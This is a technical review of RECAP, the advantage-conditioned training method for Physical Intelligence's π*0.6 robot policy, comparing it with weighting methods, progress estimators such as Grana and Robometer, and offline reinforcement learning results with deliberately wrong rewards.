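RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains a policy on both good and bad actions, each labelled as good or bad. Amin and colleagues introduced it in November 2025 to train the vision-language-action model π*0.6, and presented a revised version at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

### From steps remaining to a mark

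RECAP's estimator is a value function that predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, using the reward of −1 per step described in the first section. People label each recorded episode a success or a failure, and a failure ends with a large extra penalty. Amin and colleagues divide the total remaining reward by the length of the task's longest episode, so that values lie between −1 and 0.

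The network divides this range into 201 bins and outputs a probability for each. At every frame, it is trained to predict the bin that contains the total from that recording. The value V is the mean of the predicted distribution. If the longest episode lasts 200 seconds, neighboring bins are one second apart, but the mean can fall between them. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which GR-RL replaced with temporal-difference learning. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a critic trained with temporal-difference learning might be better, but they found theirs simple and very reliable.

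The advantage compares two values N steps apart and adds the rewards in between:

A = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t).

In fine-tuning, N is 50 steps, or one second on the robots. If the value function predicts 2,000 more steps at the start of that second and 1,850 at the end, the advantage without the scaling is −50 − 1,850 + 2,000 = 100 steps. The robot has saved two seconds compared with its usual pace. If the robot stalls and the estimate stays at 2,000, the advantage is −50.

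In pretraining, N covers the rest of the episode, so the advantage is the difference between how long the rest of the episode took and how long the value function predicted it would take. This needs only one prediction per example, but the result is noisier. A fumble in an otherwise quick recording can get a positive advantage because everything after it went well.

RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data is positive in pretraining and about 40% of the robot's own attempts are positive in fine-tuning. For folding T-shirts and shorts they chose 10%, because policies trained on the demonstrations were already reliable but slow.

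### Asking for good actions

The policy receives the good-or-bad label as a few words of text just before it predicts the actions. The label is omitted from 30% of training examples, so the same network also learns what operators and earlier policies did overall.

Write π(a|o) for the unmarked policy and π(a|I,o) for the policy with the positive mark I. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two shows how much likelier than average action a is to earn the mark. RECAP's improved policy raises that ratio to a power β:

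π̂(a|o) ∝ π(a|o) · ( π(a|I,o) / π(a|o) )^β.

With β = 1 the unmarked policy cancels out and π̂ is just π(a|I,o), so the robot only has to run with the mark set to positive. A β above 1 exaggerates the difference between the two. π*0.6 generates motions by gradually removing noise, and at each stage the program computes

unmarked prediction + β · (marked prediction − unmarked prediction).

Image generators use the same technique, classifier-free guidance, to follow a prompt more closely. Amin and colleagues found that a high β pushed actions to the edge of what the policy had learned and made the robot too aggressive. They mostly used β = 1, with values of 1.5 to 2.5 where that helped, and adjusted the threshold to control the sharpness instead.

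If the advantages are correct, Wang and colleagues' guarantee from the first section applies, so the improved policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data.

### The argument against weighting

Amin and colleagues object that advantage-weighted regression discards or heavily downweights much of the data, which makes it a kind of filtered imitation. They wanted a method that also learns from bad attempts, since a robot's practice contains many of them. A hard filter at the T-shirt threshold would discard nine-tenths of the data.

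However, the objection can't be about what an ideal learner would end up doing. Let μ(a|o) be the share of recordings with action a, as before, and q(o,a) the share of those that earned the positive mark. Then

π(a|I,o) = μ(a|o)·q(o,a) / Σ μ(a′|o)·q(o,a′).

This is the formula for weighted cloning, with q as the weight. At β = 1, an ideal learner would behave exactly as if it had cloned only the positive chunks, so any advantage of keeping the negative ones must come from how real networks learn. A network can still learn from a clumsy fold what a shirt looks like and how the robot's arms move, and the contrast with a good fold may also help.

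To compare RECAP with other methods, the team took the data used to train their final T-shirt and shorts policy and trained on it with advantage-weighted regression and a variant of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that directly raises the probability of good actions. RECAP folded by far the most items per hour. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower. PPO was stable only when the team limited each update to a very small change (0.01), and it didn't perform well. Both methods struggled to improve on the policy that RECAP started from.

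This is good evidence for RECAP as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. The weighted policy started from π0.6, whose pretraining had no marks, while RECAP started from a model already pretrained with them. The team also didn't try cloning only the positive tenth of the data, which would have directly tested whether the other nine-tenths helped.

### A wrong mark and a wrong weight

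If an estimator underrates a useful action, the policy learns little from it when actions are weighted, but still learns it when they are labelled, though it associates the action with the wrong label.

Take the crooked block from the first section. Operators let go and regrasped it in 40% of recordings and carried on in the rest. Suppose that regrasping is right, but only a fifth of the regrasps get a positive mark, while carrying on always gets one. An ideal learner would then behave as follows, drawing one chunk per second:

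| Mark at run time | Chance of a regrasp | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 100% | 1 s |
| None | 40% | 2.5 s |
| Positive, β = 1 | 12% | 8.5 s |
| Positive, β = 2 | 2.6% | 38.5 s |

With β = 1, wrong labels do the same damage as a weight of 0.2. Stronger guidance does much more damage, because β amplifies wrong labels along with right ones. But the network has still learned the regrasp, so anyone who suspects the labels are wrong can switch them off and get the recorded behavior back without retraining, which is impossible once a filter has deleted the regrasps from the training data.

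The two methods also differ when no action in some situation is marked positive. Filtering removes that situation from the training data, while labelling keeps all the examples of it, none of them paired with the word "positive". The network then has to extrapolate to a good action, and its output will probably resemble what the operators did.

None of this makes the error easier to detect, since a policy can fit wrong marks as well as right ones.

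### What RECAP does without new trials

Only the first stage of RECAP is purely offline. In that stage, the team trained the value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, used it to label the same data as good or bad, and then trained the policy on the labelled data.

Amin and colleagues next fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of the target task. At this stage they ignored the value function and marked every action positive, which they say worked slightly better. The demonstrations were hand-picked, so they probably contained little bad data to separate out. Still, marking every action positive amounts to plain cloning, and they chose it in the setting closest to most of the experiments described so far.

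They report that this fine-tuning worked better when the pretraining had used marks, so the offline marks seem to have been useful on the large, varied dataset. But the big improvements came later, after the robots had practiced.

Each round of practice has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
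2. The team fine-tunes the value function on all the data for the task so far.
3. The new value function marks the actions again. Human corrections always count as positive, whatever their estimated advantage.
4. The team fine-tunes the policy with the new marks.

Both networks restart from their pretrained versions in every round, which the team found useful for avoiding drift. Restarting also keeps a wrong label in one round from affecting the policy's weights in the next, provided that the new value function corrects it.

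### Which errors the new trials can correct

Suppose the value function assigns a crooked grasp the same value as a good one. Letting go then has a negative advantage, so the policy carries on, drops the block and fails. People label those attempts as failures, and the refitted value function lowers its estimate for crooked grasps. The old recordings of operators letting go are still in the dataset, and their advantage rises because the crooked grasp they start from now has a lower value. Practice can therefore teach the policy to let go again after it had almost stopped doing so.

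This works because people judge the new attempts, unlike in the D&A fruit experiment, where the faulty estimator graded them itself.

When the value function underrates a state, the error is harder to correct because the policy avoids that state and produces few new recordings that could reveal the mistake. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore little and depend on chance variation and human takeovers to find new solutions. A takeover can lead the policy to try an avoided route again because the operator's actions are always labelled positive. The same rule also labels an operator's hesitation or clumsy movement positive, and they note that operators can't guarantee the best behavior.

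### Laundry, boxes and espresso

The team had the robot practice five tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished within a time limit, which was 200 seconds for simple laundry and espresso, 500 for varied laundry and 600 for boxes.

| Task | New data | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 unaided attempts per round | Success above 90% after round 1; 50% more items per hour after round 2 |
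| Folding, labeling and stacking boxes | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers per round | Success rose in both rounds; boxes per hour fell in round 1, then doubled |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections | More than twice as many items per hour; about half as many failures |
| Making a double espresso | 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections, one round | More than twice as many drinks per hour; about half as many failures |
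| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts per round | 97% success after round 2 |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The espresso robot once ran for 13 hours straight.

The collar task comes closest to testing whether practice corrects a specific error. The team laid the shirt out so that the starting policy often folded it wrongly, and after two rounds the mistake had nearly disappeared. They attribute the improvement to the robot's own attempts alone, but the preprint's appendix also lists 658 correction episodes for this task, so people may have shown the robot part of the solution.

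These results show that the policies improved from round to round, but they don't show whether the value function did. Amin and colleagues don't report its accuracy after each round or how many marks changed. They also didn't try marking the new attempts with the old value function, which would help separate the effect of better marks from that of more data. They attribute the slow start on boxes to a need for more data, but bad marks in round 1 could have caused it too. In another test, on T-shirts and shorts, a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one that also used the robot's unaided attempts.

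### RePO-VLA: one batch of data

Three teams have since tested modified versions of RECAP on other robots. Liufu, Guo and colleagues made the fairest comparison on a fixed budget in *RePO-VLA* (May 2026). They used RLinf's reimplementation of RECAP with π0.5 and left out the repeated practice. They gave RECAP 50 or 100 extra episodes and their own method, RePO-VLA, 100. The operator who ran the tests didn't know which policy was being tested.

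The robot poured water and folded a towel. It did each task ten times under normal conditions and ten times with someone disturbing the robot once per trial, for example by moving an object or making it slip.

| Training | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successful demonstrations | 7/20 | 4/20 | 11/40 |
| RECAP, 50 extra episodes | 11/20 | 6/20 | 17/40 |
| RECAP, 100 extra episodes | 15/20 | 12/20 | 27/40 |
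| RePO-VLA, 100 extra episodes | 14/20 | 13/20 | 27/40 |

RECAP with 100 extra episodes clearly beat cloning, so a single offline round can be worthwhile. But the cloned policy didn't get the extra episodes, so this result doesn't show how much the good and bad labels contributed. The tie with RePO-VLA doesn't compare the methods alone either, because RECAP's episodes came from ordinary attempts by π0.5, while RePO-VLA's came from deliberately caused mishaps and their corrections.

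RePO-VLA replaces the good and bad labels with a number from 0 to 1. Successful episodes and corrections get 1, and the mistakes before a correction get 0. An estimator is used only for complete failures, where it scores how closely the video resembles successful ones. Liufu and colleagues multiply this score by (1 − t/T)³, so the label falls to 0 by the end of the attempt. Halfway through, the factor is 1/8. At run time, the input label is always 1.

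They tested the effect of the labels on the towel task, using four times the original amount of recovery data. The policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the labels and in 4 of 20 on the same data without them. Cloning only the successes gave 6 of 20, so on this task the extra data helped only with labels. Weighting the data with RA-BC and SARM's scores gave 7 of 20, five of them in undisturbed trials. That result favors conditioning over weighting, but the two methods also used different estimators, and SARM's scores sometimes rose after a failure or oscillated while the robot tried to regrasp.

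Liufu and colleagues also ran one policy with the input set to 0 instead of 1. It still folded the towel in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 22 of 30 when the input was 1. A real network evidently doesn't separate good and bad actions as fully as the formula suggests. A mislabelled action may therefore remain partly available at run time, but a correct label also does less to suppress a bad action.

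### A robot fleet: gains on one task in five

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes training on up to 96 robots and uses RECAP as a baseline. The policy, based on π0, had already learned from demonstrations and human takeovers, but its pretraining did not include good or bad labels. The researchers then ran one offline round of RECAP. They trained a small value function for each task on top of a frozen image model, rather than one large value function for all tasks. They labelled the top 30% of actions as positive, along with all human corrections. They tested the policy on two robots that had collected none of the data.

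| Task | Before | After one round of RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 118/120 | 114/120 |
| Folding clothes | 103/120 | 110/120 |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 72/120 | 99/120 |
| Assembling a stool | 98/120 | 102/120 |
| Packing a phone | 95/120 | 90/120 |

The charger result is far too large to be luck. On the other four tasks combined, successes barely changed, from 414 to 416 out of 480.

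One possible reason is that RECAP labels every correction positive. If the recordings are of similar length, people controlled the robot in about 58% of the flower data and 29% of the charger data. When that many labels come from corrections, "positive" mostly means that a person was controlling the robot, and the value function has little influence. The charger task also had the most room for improvement, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

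*Learning from Fleet Experience* proposes a different method, FERT, which uses no value function. FERT clones only the robots' successful attempts and gives extra weight to moments that resemble the last few seconds before a failure. It scored 118 out of 120 on packing a phone, but it had far more data than RECAP: 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one day, while RECAP had 1,436 recordings for that task and no further practice. The comparison therefore shows that a single offline round of RECAP can produce only modest gains, but it doesn't show that RECAP would do worse than FERT with equal data.

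### Meituan: marks from the operator

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a November report from the robotics team of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a version of RECAP that trains the value function on successes and failures but leaves failed attempts out of the policy's training data, because the policy then performed better. This result counts against RECAP's main argument, but it doesn't quite show that bad data is useless. The team's version marks actions as positive or leaves them unmarked, so the failures would have entered the training without being labelled as bad.

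The team also tried labelling data without an estimator. When the robot is about to fail, the operator pauses it, returns it to an earlier position and demonstrates a better continuation. The robot's original segment gets a negative label and the operator's replacement gets a positive one. At run time, the program moves the prediction toward the one conditioned on a positive label and away from the one conditioned on a negative label.

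This method uses the operator's judgment instead of the value function's, and each pair compares two continuations from the same starting point. A robot trained with it plugged in an Ethernet cable in 21 of 30 trials, outperforming one trained with RECAP on the same demonstrations and corrections.

Some labels can still be wrong, since the robot may have acted well for a second or two before its mistake. But if the operator's replacement actions begin in much the same way, those early actions appear under both labels, and the difference between the two predictions there is close to zero.

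## Grana and Robometer: one training rule, several estimators

If one method trains a better policy than another, the reason could be the estimator, the training rule or the data. Chen and colleagues isolated the estimator in the T-shirt experiment by using ReWiND's scores in SARM's weighting rule, and the policy got worse. Two projects from 2026 make similar swaps with other estimators and other uses of the scores. Each comparison keeps the recordings, the starting policy and the conversion from progress to training signal the same, so any difference between the policies comes from the estimators or from chance.

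Even with the same threshold, changing the estimator can change how much data the policy learns from, because noisier gains usually fall below the threshold more often.

### How Grana adds up subtasks

Researchers at NVIDIA and two universities published *Grana* in 2026. Their estimator receives camera images and a written list of the task's subtasks in order. It first picks the subtask that the robot is still working on, then estimates how much of that subtask is done. If k subtasks come before it in a list of K, and p is the progress within it, the overall progress is

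P = (k + p) / K.

Assembling a model airplane takes nine subtasks. With six finished and a screw halfway in, progress is 6.5/9. If the robot drops the screw, p falls from 0.5 to 0 and progress falls to 6/9, so the robot keeps credit for the six finished subtasks.

If Grana picks a neighboring subtask by mistake, the error is limited because Grana is trained to output 1 for a subtask that is already finished and 0 for one that hasn't started. For example, when the true value is 6.5/9, picking the next subtask gives (7 + 0)/9 and picking the previous one gives (5 + 1)/9, each off by half a subtask.

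To create the training labels, people mark the end of each subtask and any stretch where the robot is clumsy or fails. A program turns these marks into a progress curve. Normal movement raises progress 20 times as fast as clumsy movement, and a failure holds progress within the subtask at zero until the robot starts to recover. In one recording, the robot lost the screw, picked up the drill anyway, held it over the empty hole and put it back. The label stayed at 6/9 for those 19 seconds, then rose as the robot picked up the screw again and inserted it.

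The same split into subtasks also helps a general model. On a toy-car assembly task, GPT-6 Astra's direct estimates had a typical error of 1.58 subtasks. The error fell to 0.52 when it first picked a subtask and then scored it. But scoring one frame per second costs about $38 per recording, so scoring all 30, as the weighting below requires, would cost more than $1,100. Grana runs on a single graphics card and takes about 0.16 seconds per score.

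### Weighted cloning on two assembly tasks

For weighted cloning, the *Grana* team computes the gain between neighboring frames, a thirtieth of a second apart, and turns it into a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0. The thresholds are easiest to read as a pace:

| Whose action | Weight 1 if progress is faster than | Weight 0 if progress falls faster than |
|---|---|---|
| A person's | one subtask per 9.5 s | one subtask per 26 s |
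| The policy's | one subtask per 6.7 s | one subtask per 17 s |

Everything in between gets 0.5. The team uses separate thresholds because people start from more varied situations and move in more varied ways.

A stalled action has a gain of zero, so it keeps half the full weight. The two test tasks take three to five minutes and have nine or ten subtasks, so each subtask takes roughly 20 to 30 seconds on average. An action at that pace also gets a weight of 0.5. The rule favors fast progress and removes actions that clearly lose progress, but it doesn't distinguish slow progress from no progress.

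The weights also depend on very small differences in estimated progress. After training on 100 labeled recordings of the airplane task, Grana had a typical error of 0.26 subtasks, about 75 times the gain at which a person's action gets full weight. As with SARM, the weights can help only if the errors in neighboring frames nearly cancel. When they don't, the cap on the weights limits the harm. If Grana switches to the wrong subtask for one frame and the estimate jumps by half a subtask, that frame gets a weight of 1, twice that of a stalled frame. An exponential weight with τ = 50 would give it 16 times the weight of a stalled frame.

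The team started with a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations, which succeeded in 25% of trials. For each task, they recorded 12 more runs of this policy with human corrections, then trained on all the data using Grana's weights, SARM2's weights, or no weights. In round 2, they started from the best policy of round 1 and replaced the 12 recordings with 12 of that policy's successful attempts.

| Round | Weights | Airplane | Car |
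|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| 1 | SARM2 | 4/12 | 5/12 |
| 1 | Grana | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| 2 | None | 6/12 | 5/12 |
| 2 | Grana | 9/12 | 8/12 |

The more accurate estimator produced the better policy. Grana and SARM2 learned from the same 100 labeled recordings per task, but Grana's typical errors were 0.26 and 0.32 subtasks, compared with 0.46 and 0.47 for SARM2. SARM2's weights did no better than plain cloning. Grana's weights led to success in 14 of 24 trials and SARM2's in 9 of 24, but that difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The evidence that Grana's weights beat no weights is somewhat stronger. Over both rounds, they led to success in 31 of 48 trials, compared with 21 of 48 without weights, a difference of twice the standard error.

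SARM2's scores worked well with RA-BC on the shorts and whiteboard tasks, where RA-BC gave no weight to any negative gain. The rule here still gives half weight to a small negative gain, which may explain part of SARM2's poor result. The *Grana* paper doesn't report what share of actions each estimator's scores removed, which would help to settle this.

In round 2, all the new recordings ended in success, so a filter that keeps successful recordings would have kept every one. Any benefit had to come from telling good moments from bad ones within successful recordings.

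### Grana's scores as a reward

The same team also used progress as a reward in offline reinforcement learning. They chose two tasks that Grana had never trained on, inserting a star-shaped piece and moving tubes from a box to a rack, and had each estimator score the same 50 and 45 recorded attempts. The reward for a chunk of 20 steps is the discounted sum of its gains,

r = Σ γ^j · ( P at step t+j+1 − P at step t+j ), with j from 0 to 19 and γ = 0.997.

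Two standard algorithms turn these rewards into a policy. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a critic to predict the total reward that follows each recorded chunk, without evaluating actions that are not in the data. Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization (BPPO) then starts from the cloned policy and gradually raises the probability of chunks with a positive advantage, using small updates.

This makes a different demand on the estimator than weighting does. Ignore the discount for a moment. If the gains from now until the end of the recording are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

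(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_{T−1}) = P_T − P₀.

The current score P₀ is the same whatever the robot does next, so only the final score affects how the critic ranks actions. An ideal critic would therefore rank a useful release correctly even if the estimator scores it as a setback, as long as the release leads to a higher final score. However, a high final score for a failed attempt would still distort the ranking.

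The discount weakens this. If the critic discounts later chunks at the same rate, the final score of a 300-step recording makes up 41% of the total, and the earlier scores make up the rest.

With Grana's rewards, the policy inserted the star in 13 of 20 trials and moved the tubes in 8 of 12. The best results with any other estimator were 10 of 20 and 5 of 12. Neither lead is conclusive, and together they amount to about 1.5 standard errors.

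The team had measured the prediction error of four of these estimators on 50 unfamiliar tasks. Grana had the lowest error, 0.180 on the 0–1 progress scale, followed by Robometer at 0.227. On both policy tasks, an estimator with a lower error always led to a policy that was at least as good. Four estimators can be ranked in 24 ways, so a full match on both tasks is unlikely to be luck, although counting ties as matches makes a chance match more likely. The reference curves also follow Grana's labeling rules, which puts estimators that define progress differently at a disadvantage.

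### Robometer: offline learning and choosing data

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator on more than a million recordings, including many failures. It outputs a progress value for each frame and also predicts which of two recordings shows the task done better. These comparisons let it learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels.

For offline learning, the team mixed expert and clumsy demonstrations of two tasks on a small robot arm and trained policies with IQL. They compared Robometer's rewards with those of RoboReward, a model that rates progress from 1 to 5, and with a reward only for success. On average, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the better of the other two. Policies trained with RoboReward did about as well as those rewarded only for success. Liang and colleagues blame RoboReward's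 coarse scale, which gives little guidance between levels, and its high ratings for poor recordings.

Each reward was tested with three discount factors, and the reported figures come from the best checkpoint, which inflates all of them. Robometer worked best with the steepest discount, 0.9 per step. At that rate, a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% of its value, so the policy must have depended mainly on scores in the near future and very little on the final one.

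The second experiment is closer to filtering. It used unlabeled "play" data, in which operators of a two-armed robot did many different things. The team compared Robometer with RoboReward, the image–text model SigLIP, and STRAP, a method for retrieving parts of recordings. They used each method to pick the 100 most useful segments for each instruction, then fine-tuned π0.5 on those segments. Policies trained on the segments picked with Robometer succeeded in 65% of 20 trials at stirring a pot and 70% of 20 trials at opening a drawer, while no alternative got above 15% on either task.

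Every method picked the same number of segments, so the amount of data kept can't explain a gap this large. According to Liang and colleagues, the alternatives often found the right task but chose more failed and clumsy attempts at it. The tested policy used Robometer's comparisons between recordings, not its progress values. The result therefore supports using Robometer to judge whole segments, but it is little evidence about the accuracy of its gains.

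### Five estimators on the same recordings

The most detailed comparison of estimators comes from the GR-BC project. Besides the 100 marked setbacks, Li and colleagues scored 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each of four precise assembly tasks. They tested the estimators already described and Robo-Dopamine, which compares images from before and after a movement. The last two columns are averages over the four tasks.

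| Estimator | Gap between final scores of successes and failures | Setbacks registered | Successes recognized | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.003 | 0/100 | 30/30 | 1/30 |
| SARM | 0.24 | 48/100 | 26/30 | 14/30 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.29 | 59/100 | 29/30 | 8/30 |
| Robometer | 0.16 | 69/100 | 30/30 | 6/30 |
| GR-BC's graph | 0.97 | 92/100 | 30/30 | 30/30 |

The graph ranks first and ReWiND last or nearly last on most measures. Between them, SARM, Robo-Dopamine and Robometer rank in exactly opposite orders on rejected failures and on registered setbacks, so a team choosing one of these three from this table would first have to decide whether accepting failures or missing setbacks is the worse mistake.

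The conditions weren't equal. SARM ran without stage labels, Robometer received only wrist-camera video, and the graph already contained the recordings being scored and their outcomes. Li and colleagues checked how much that last advantage mattered on one task, tightening screws. They built a graph from 100 successful demonstrations and added new attempts one at a time without their outcomes. The graph still correctly classified 16 of 18 successes and all 17 failures.

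The policy results are less useful for comparing estimators, because Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with each one. Their closest comparison is between GR-BC and RA-BC with a SARM-style estimator. GR-BC won, but the two methods also use different weighting rules, and RA-BC's settings look unfavorable. The SARM-style estimator's training labels rise evenly over recordings that average 376 to 1,517 frames, depending on the task, and a chunk has 30 frames, so the average gain per chunk should be between 0.02 and 0.08. With κ at 0.01, an average chunk gets full weight on every task, and RA-BC becomes close to plain behavior cloning.

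The comparison with unweighted training is cleaner. Three policy models were each trained to insert a graphics card, using the same data with and without the graph's weights. After three rounds, X-VLA succeeded in 92% of trials with weights and 63% without them. The figures were 93% and 55% for π0.5, and 35% and 14% for the smaller SmolVLA. Even with a very good estimator, the weighted policies were ahead by only 2 to 6 percentage points after the first round.

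### When progress gets a negative score

An accurate estimator can still give a useful action a low score. Qing, Kong and colleagues (*PF-RL*, 2026) trained an estimator to predict how many action chunks are left until the goal. As in RECAP, the advantage A compares progress with the usual pace, so a chunk that brings the goal one chunk closer scores 0 and one that makes no progress scores −1.

For each of four tasks, the team marked 10 segments each of progress, stagnation and regression in robot attempts, 120 segments in all. On every task, the median advantage was highest for progress and lowest for regression. But some segments in which the robot was clearly advancing scored near or below zero.

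This follows from the definition. A chunk that brings the goal only 0.6 chunks closer makes progress but scores −0.4. The estimator's training also favors the quicker outcomes in the data, which pushes chunks of ordinary speed below zero. A filter that deleted everything with a negative advantage would delete both kinds of chunk.

Qing and colleagues avoid this by weighting each chunk by exp(A/β), with β = 1.5 on the real robot. The slow but useful chunk gets a weight of 0.77 and the stalled one 0.51, compared with 1 for a chunk at the usual pace. This down-weighting is mild, and offline training also had a small effect. Successes in 20 trials rose from 15 to 16 for folding clothes and from 14 to 17 for stacking plates, which could be chance. After two rounds of practice with human corrections, both tasks reached 19.

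Only the order of the three groups is reliable here. A raw gain of zero means no progress, while an advantage of zero means progress at the usual pace, so a threshold that works with one estimator can be badly wrong for another.

### Which measure predicts the policy

Correlation with time, which GVL's value-order correlation measures, is the worst guide. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer and tested them on unfamiliar recordings. The ranking score in the table is 1 if the final scores put every failed, mediocre and successful attempt in the right order.

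| Version of Robometer | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts | Gap between final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score doubled and the gap quadrupled, while the correlation with time barely changed. RoboReward's correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.88, yet its policies did far worse. A high correlation is almost no evidence of how well the policy will perform, though a very low one can still indicate a broken estimator, as it did for GVL on the drawer task.

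Separation of final scores is the better of the other two measures for choosing whole recordings, and for offline reinforcement learning when later rewards are discounted only slightly. Robometer scored 0.64 to RoboReward's 0.50 on ranking attempts and also produced much better policies. But good separation isn't enough for weighting chunks. An estimator that output t/T for every success and 0 for every failure would separate the two perfectly, but its gains wouldn't distinguish one chunk of a recording from another.

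Setback detection is the better guide there. In the most direct test, Qin and colleagues applied the same weighting rule to scores from an ordinary estimator and from one trained on marked retries. Success was 63% with the ordinary estimator and 80% with the other. But setback detection is hard to measure. *Grana* counts a failure as detected if the lowest score in the next three seconds is below both the score before the failure and the score after the recovery. With one score per second, random scores would pass 60% of the time. The public version of Robometer did hardly better, passing 58% of the time on the airplane task and 69% on the car task. An estimator that lowers its score at every retreat would also do well on such a test, but filtering with it would remove useful recoveries from the training data.

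The team therefore also checks whether a well-executed moment scores higher than a badly executed one from the same subtask in another recording. Random scores would pass this check half the time. Robometer passed 69% of the time on the airplane task and 45% on the car task. After retraining on Grana's labels, it passed 84% and 87% of the time, respectively.

Grana's error measure combines these requirements, because its reference curves fall at failures, rise during recoveries and end below 1 if the task isn't finished. It is also the measure that ranked four estimators in the same order as their policies. Annotators have to label the failures first, which took them about a minute and a half per minute of video.

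## Offline learning from deliberately wrong rewards

In most of the comparisons so far, a worse estimator led to a worse policy. But in an earlier paper, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on recorded data with rewards that were zero everywhere or the exact opposite of the true ones, and many of the policies were still good. If offline learning can work with a completely wrong reward, small errors in a progress estimate may not matter much. Whether this applies to filtering and weighting depends on why the wrong rewards still produced good policies.

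### Thirty datasets with the wrong reward

The team kept the recorded observations and actions but replaced the reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a public benchmark in which simulated robots hop, walk or run. The team generated the other 15 in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each Meta-World dataset has 10 recordings of a scripted expert and 100 of the same script with random noise added to its actions.

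In total, they trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. Two of these, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about anything the data doesn't cover. The others were CQL, the Decision Transformer and IQL (the algorithm from the Grana and Robometer experiments).

The table gives some of ATAC's results on D4RL, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data comes from a half-trained policy, and "medium-replay" data comes from the many policies that training passed through.

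| Dataset | Plain cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert mixed | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. The negated reward penalizes both. Yet the policy trained with it on the medium data stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the policy trained on the true reward and 541 for plain cloning. ATAC with negated rewards beat plain cloning on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point.

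Learning from wrong rewards also failed on several datasets. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, every wrong reward made ATAC much worse than cloning. On the hopper's medium-replay data, ATAC still beat cloning but scored only about half as high as with the true reward. CQL almost completely failed on the walker. On the medium data, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards and 14.5 with negated ones.

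The good results also depended on information that wasn't in the datasets. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the algorithm's pessimism, ran the resulting policies, and kept the one with the best true score. They then retrained with new random seeds for the final results. Someone who can't run the policy, or has only the wrong reward to judge it by, can't choose the setting this way.

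### Why a hopper with negated rewards stays up

If the negated reward is −1 for every step the hopper stays up, and each later step counts 1% less than the one before, staying up forever gives a total reward of −100. Falling after ten steps gives about −9.6, so a learner that could practice freely would learn to fall over.

Now suppose the recordings stop just before each fall. The data doesn't show what comes next, so a pessimistic algorithm gives it a very low value, say −200, the lowest that ATAC's settings allow for a reward of −1 per step. Falling after ten steps is now worth −9.6 − 0.904 × 200, or about −190. Staying up is worth −100, so the policy stays up. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the recorded data the survival instinct.

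The hopper could stay up without moving forward, but it moves forward because the recordings contain few other ways to stay up for long. In the medium data, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. The medium-replay data contains more varied behavior, including more ways to survive without doing well. The HalfCheetah can't fall, and all its recordings last 1,000 steps, so the faster ones don't survive longer than the slower ones.

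The result also depends on how the recordings end. When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they removed the moments when the hopper or walker fell, because otherwise lying on the ground would have counted as staying within the data. In Meta-World, they marked each success as a final state where the robot can stay forever, while failed recordings stopped after 500 steps. Without these marks, successes and failures would have had the same length, and staying within the data would generally have favored neither.

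Deleting data therefore affects a pessimistic learner more than a cloned policy. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed every unsafe moment from 16 datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 of them, compared with 7 for the best specialized safety algorithm on each dataset. A pessimistic learner avoids situations whose data the filter has removed. If a progress filter wrongly deleted every recovery from a jammed plug, a pessimistic learner would at least have an incentive to avoid jamming the plug, but a cloned policy wouldn't.

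### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much a wrong reward can cost. Let J(π) be the true reward that a policy π can expect, with later rewards discounted. If π* is the best policy and π̂ the learned one, then with high probability

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι),

where ι becomes small with enough data and pessimism. The main conditions are:

- The data covers everything the best policy does.
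- The algorithm is pessimistic enough that leaving the data costs more than the wrong reward could pay for it.
- Leaving the data only slightly can't earn much extra wrong reward.
- Any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward is at most ε worse than the best policy on the true one.

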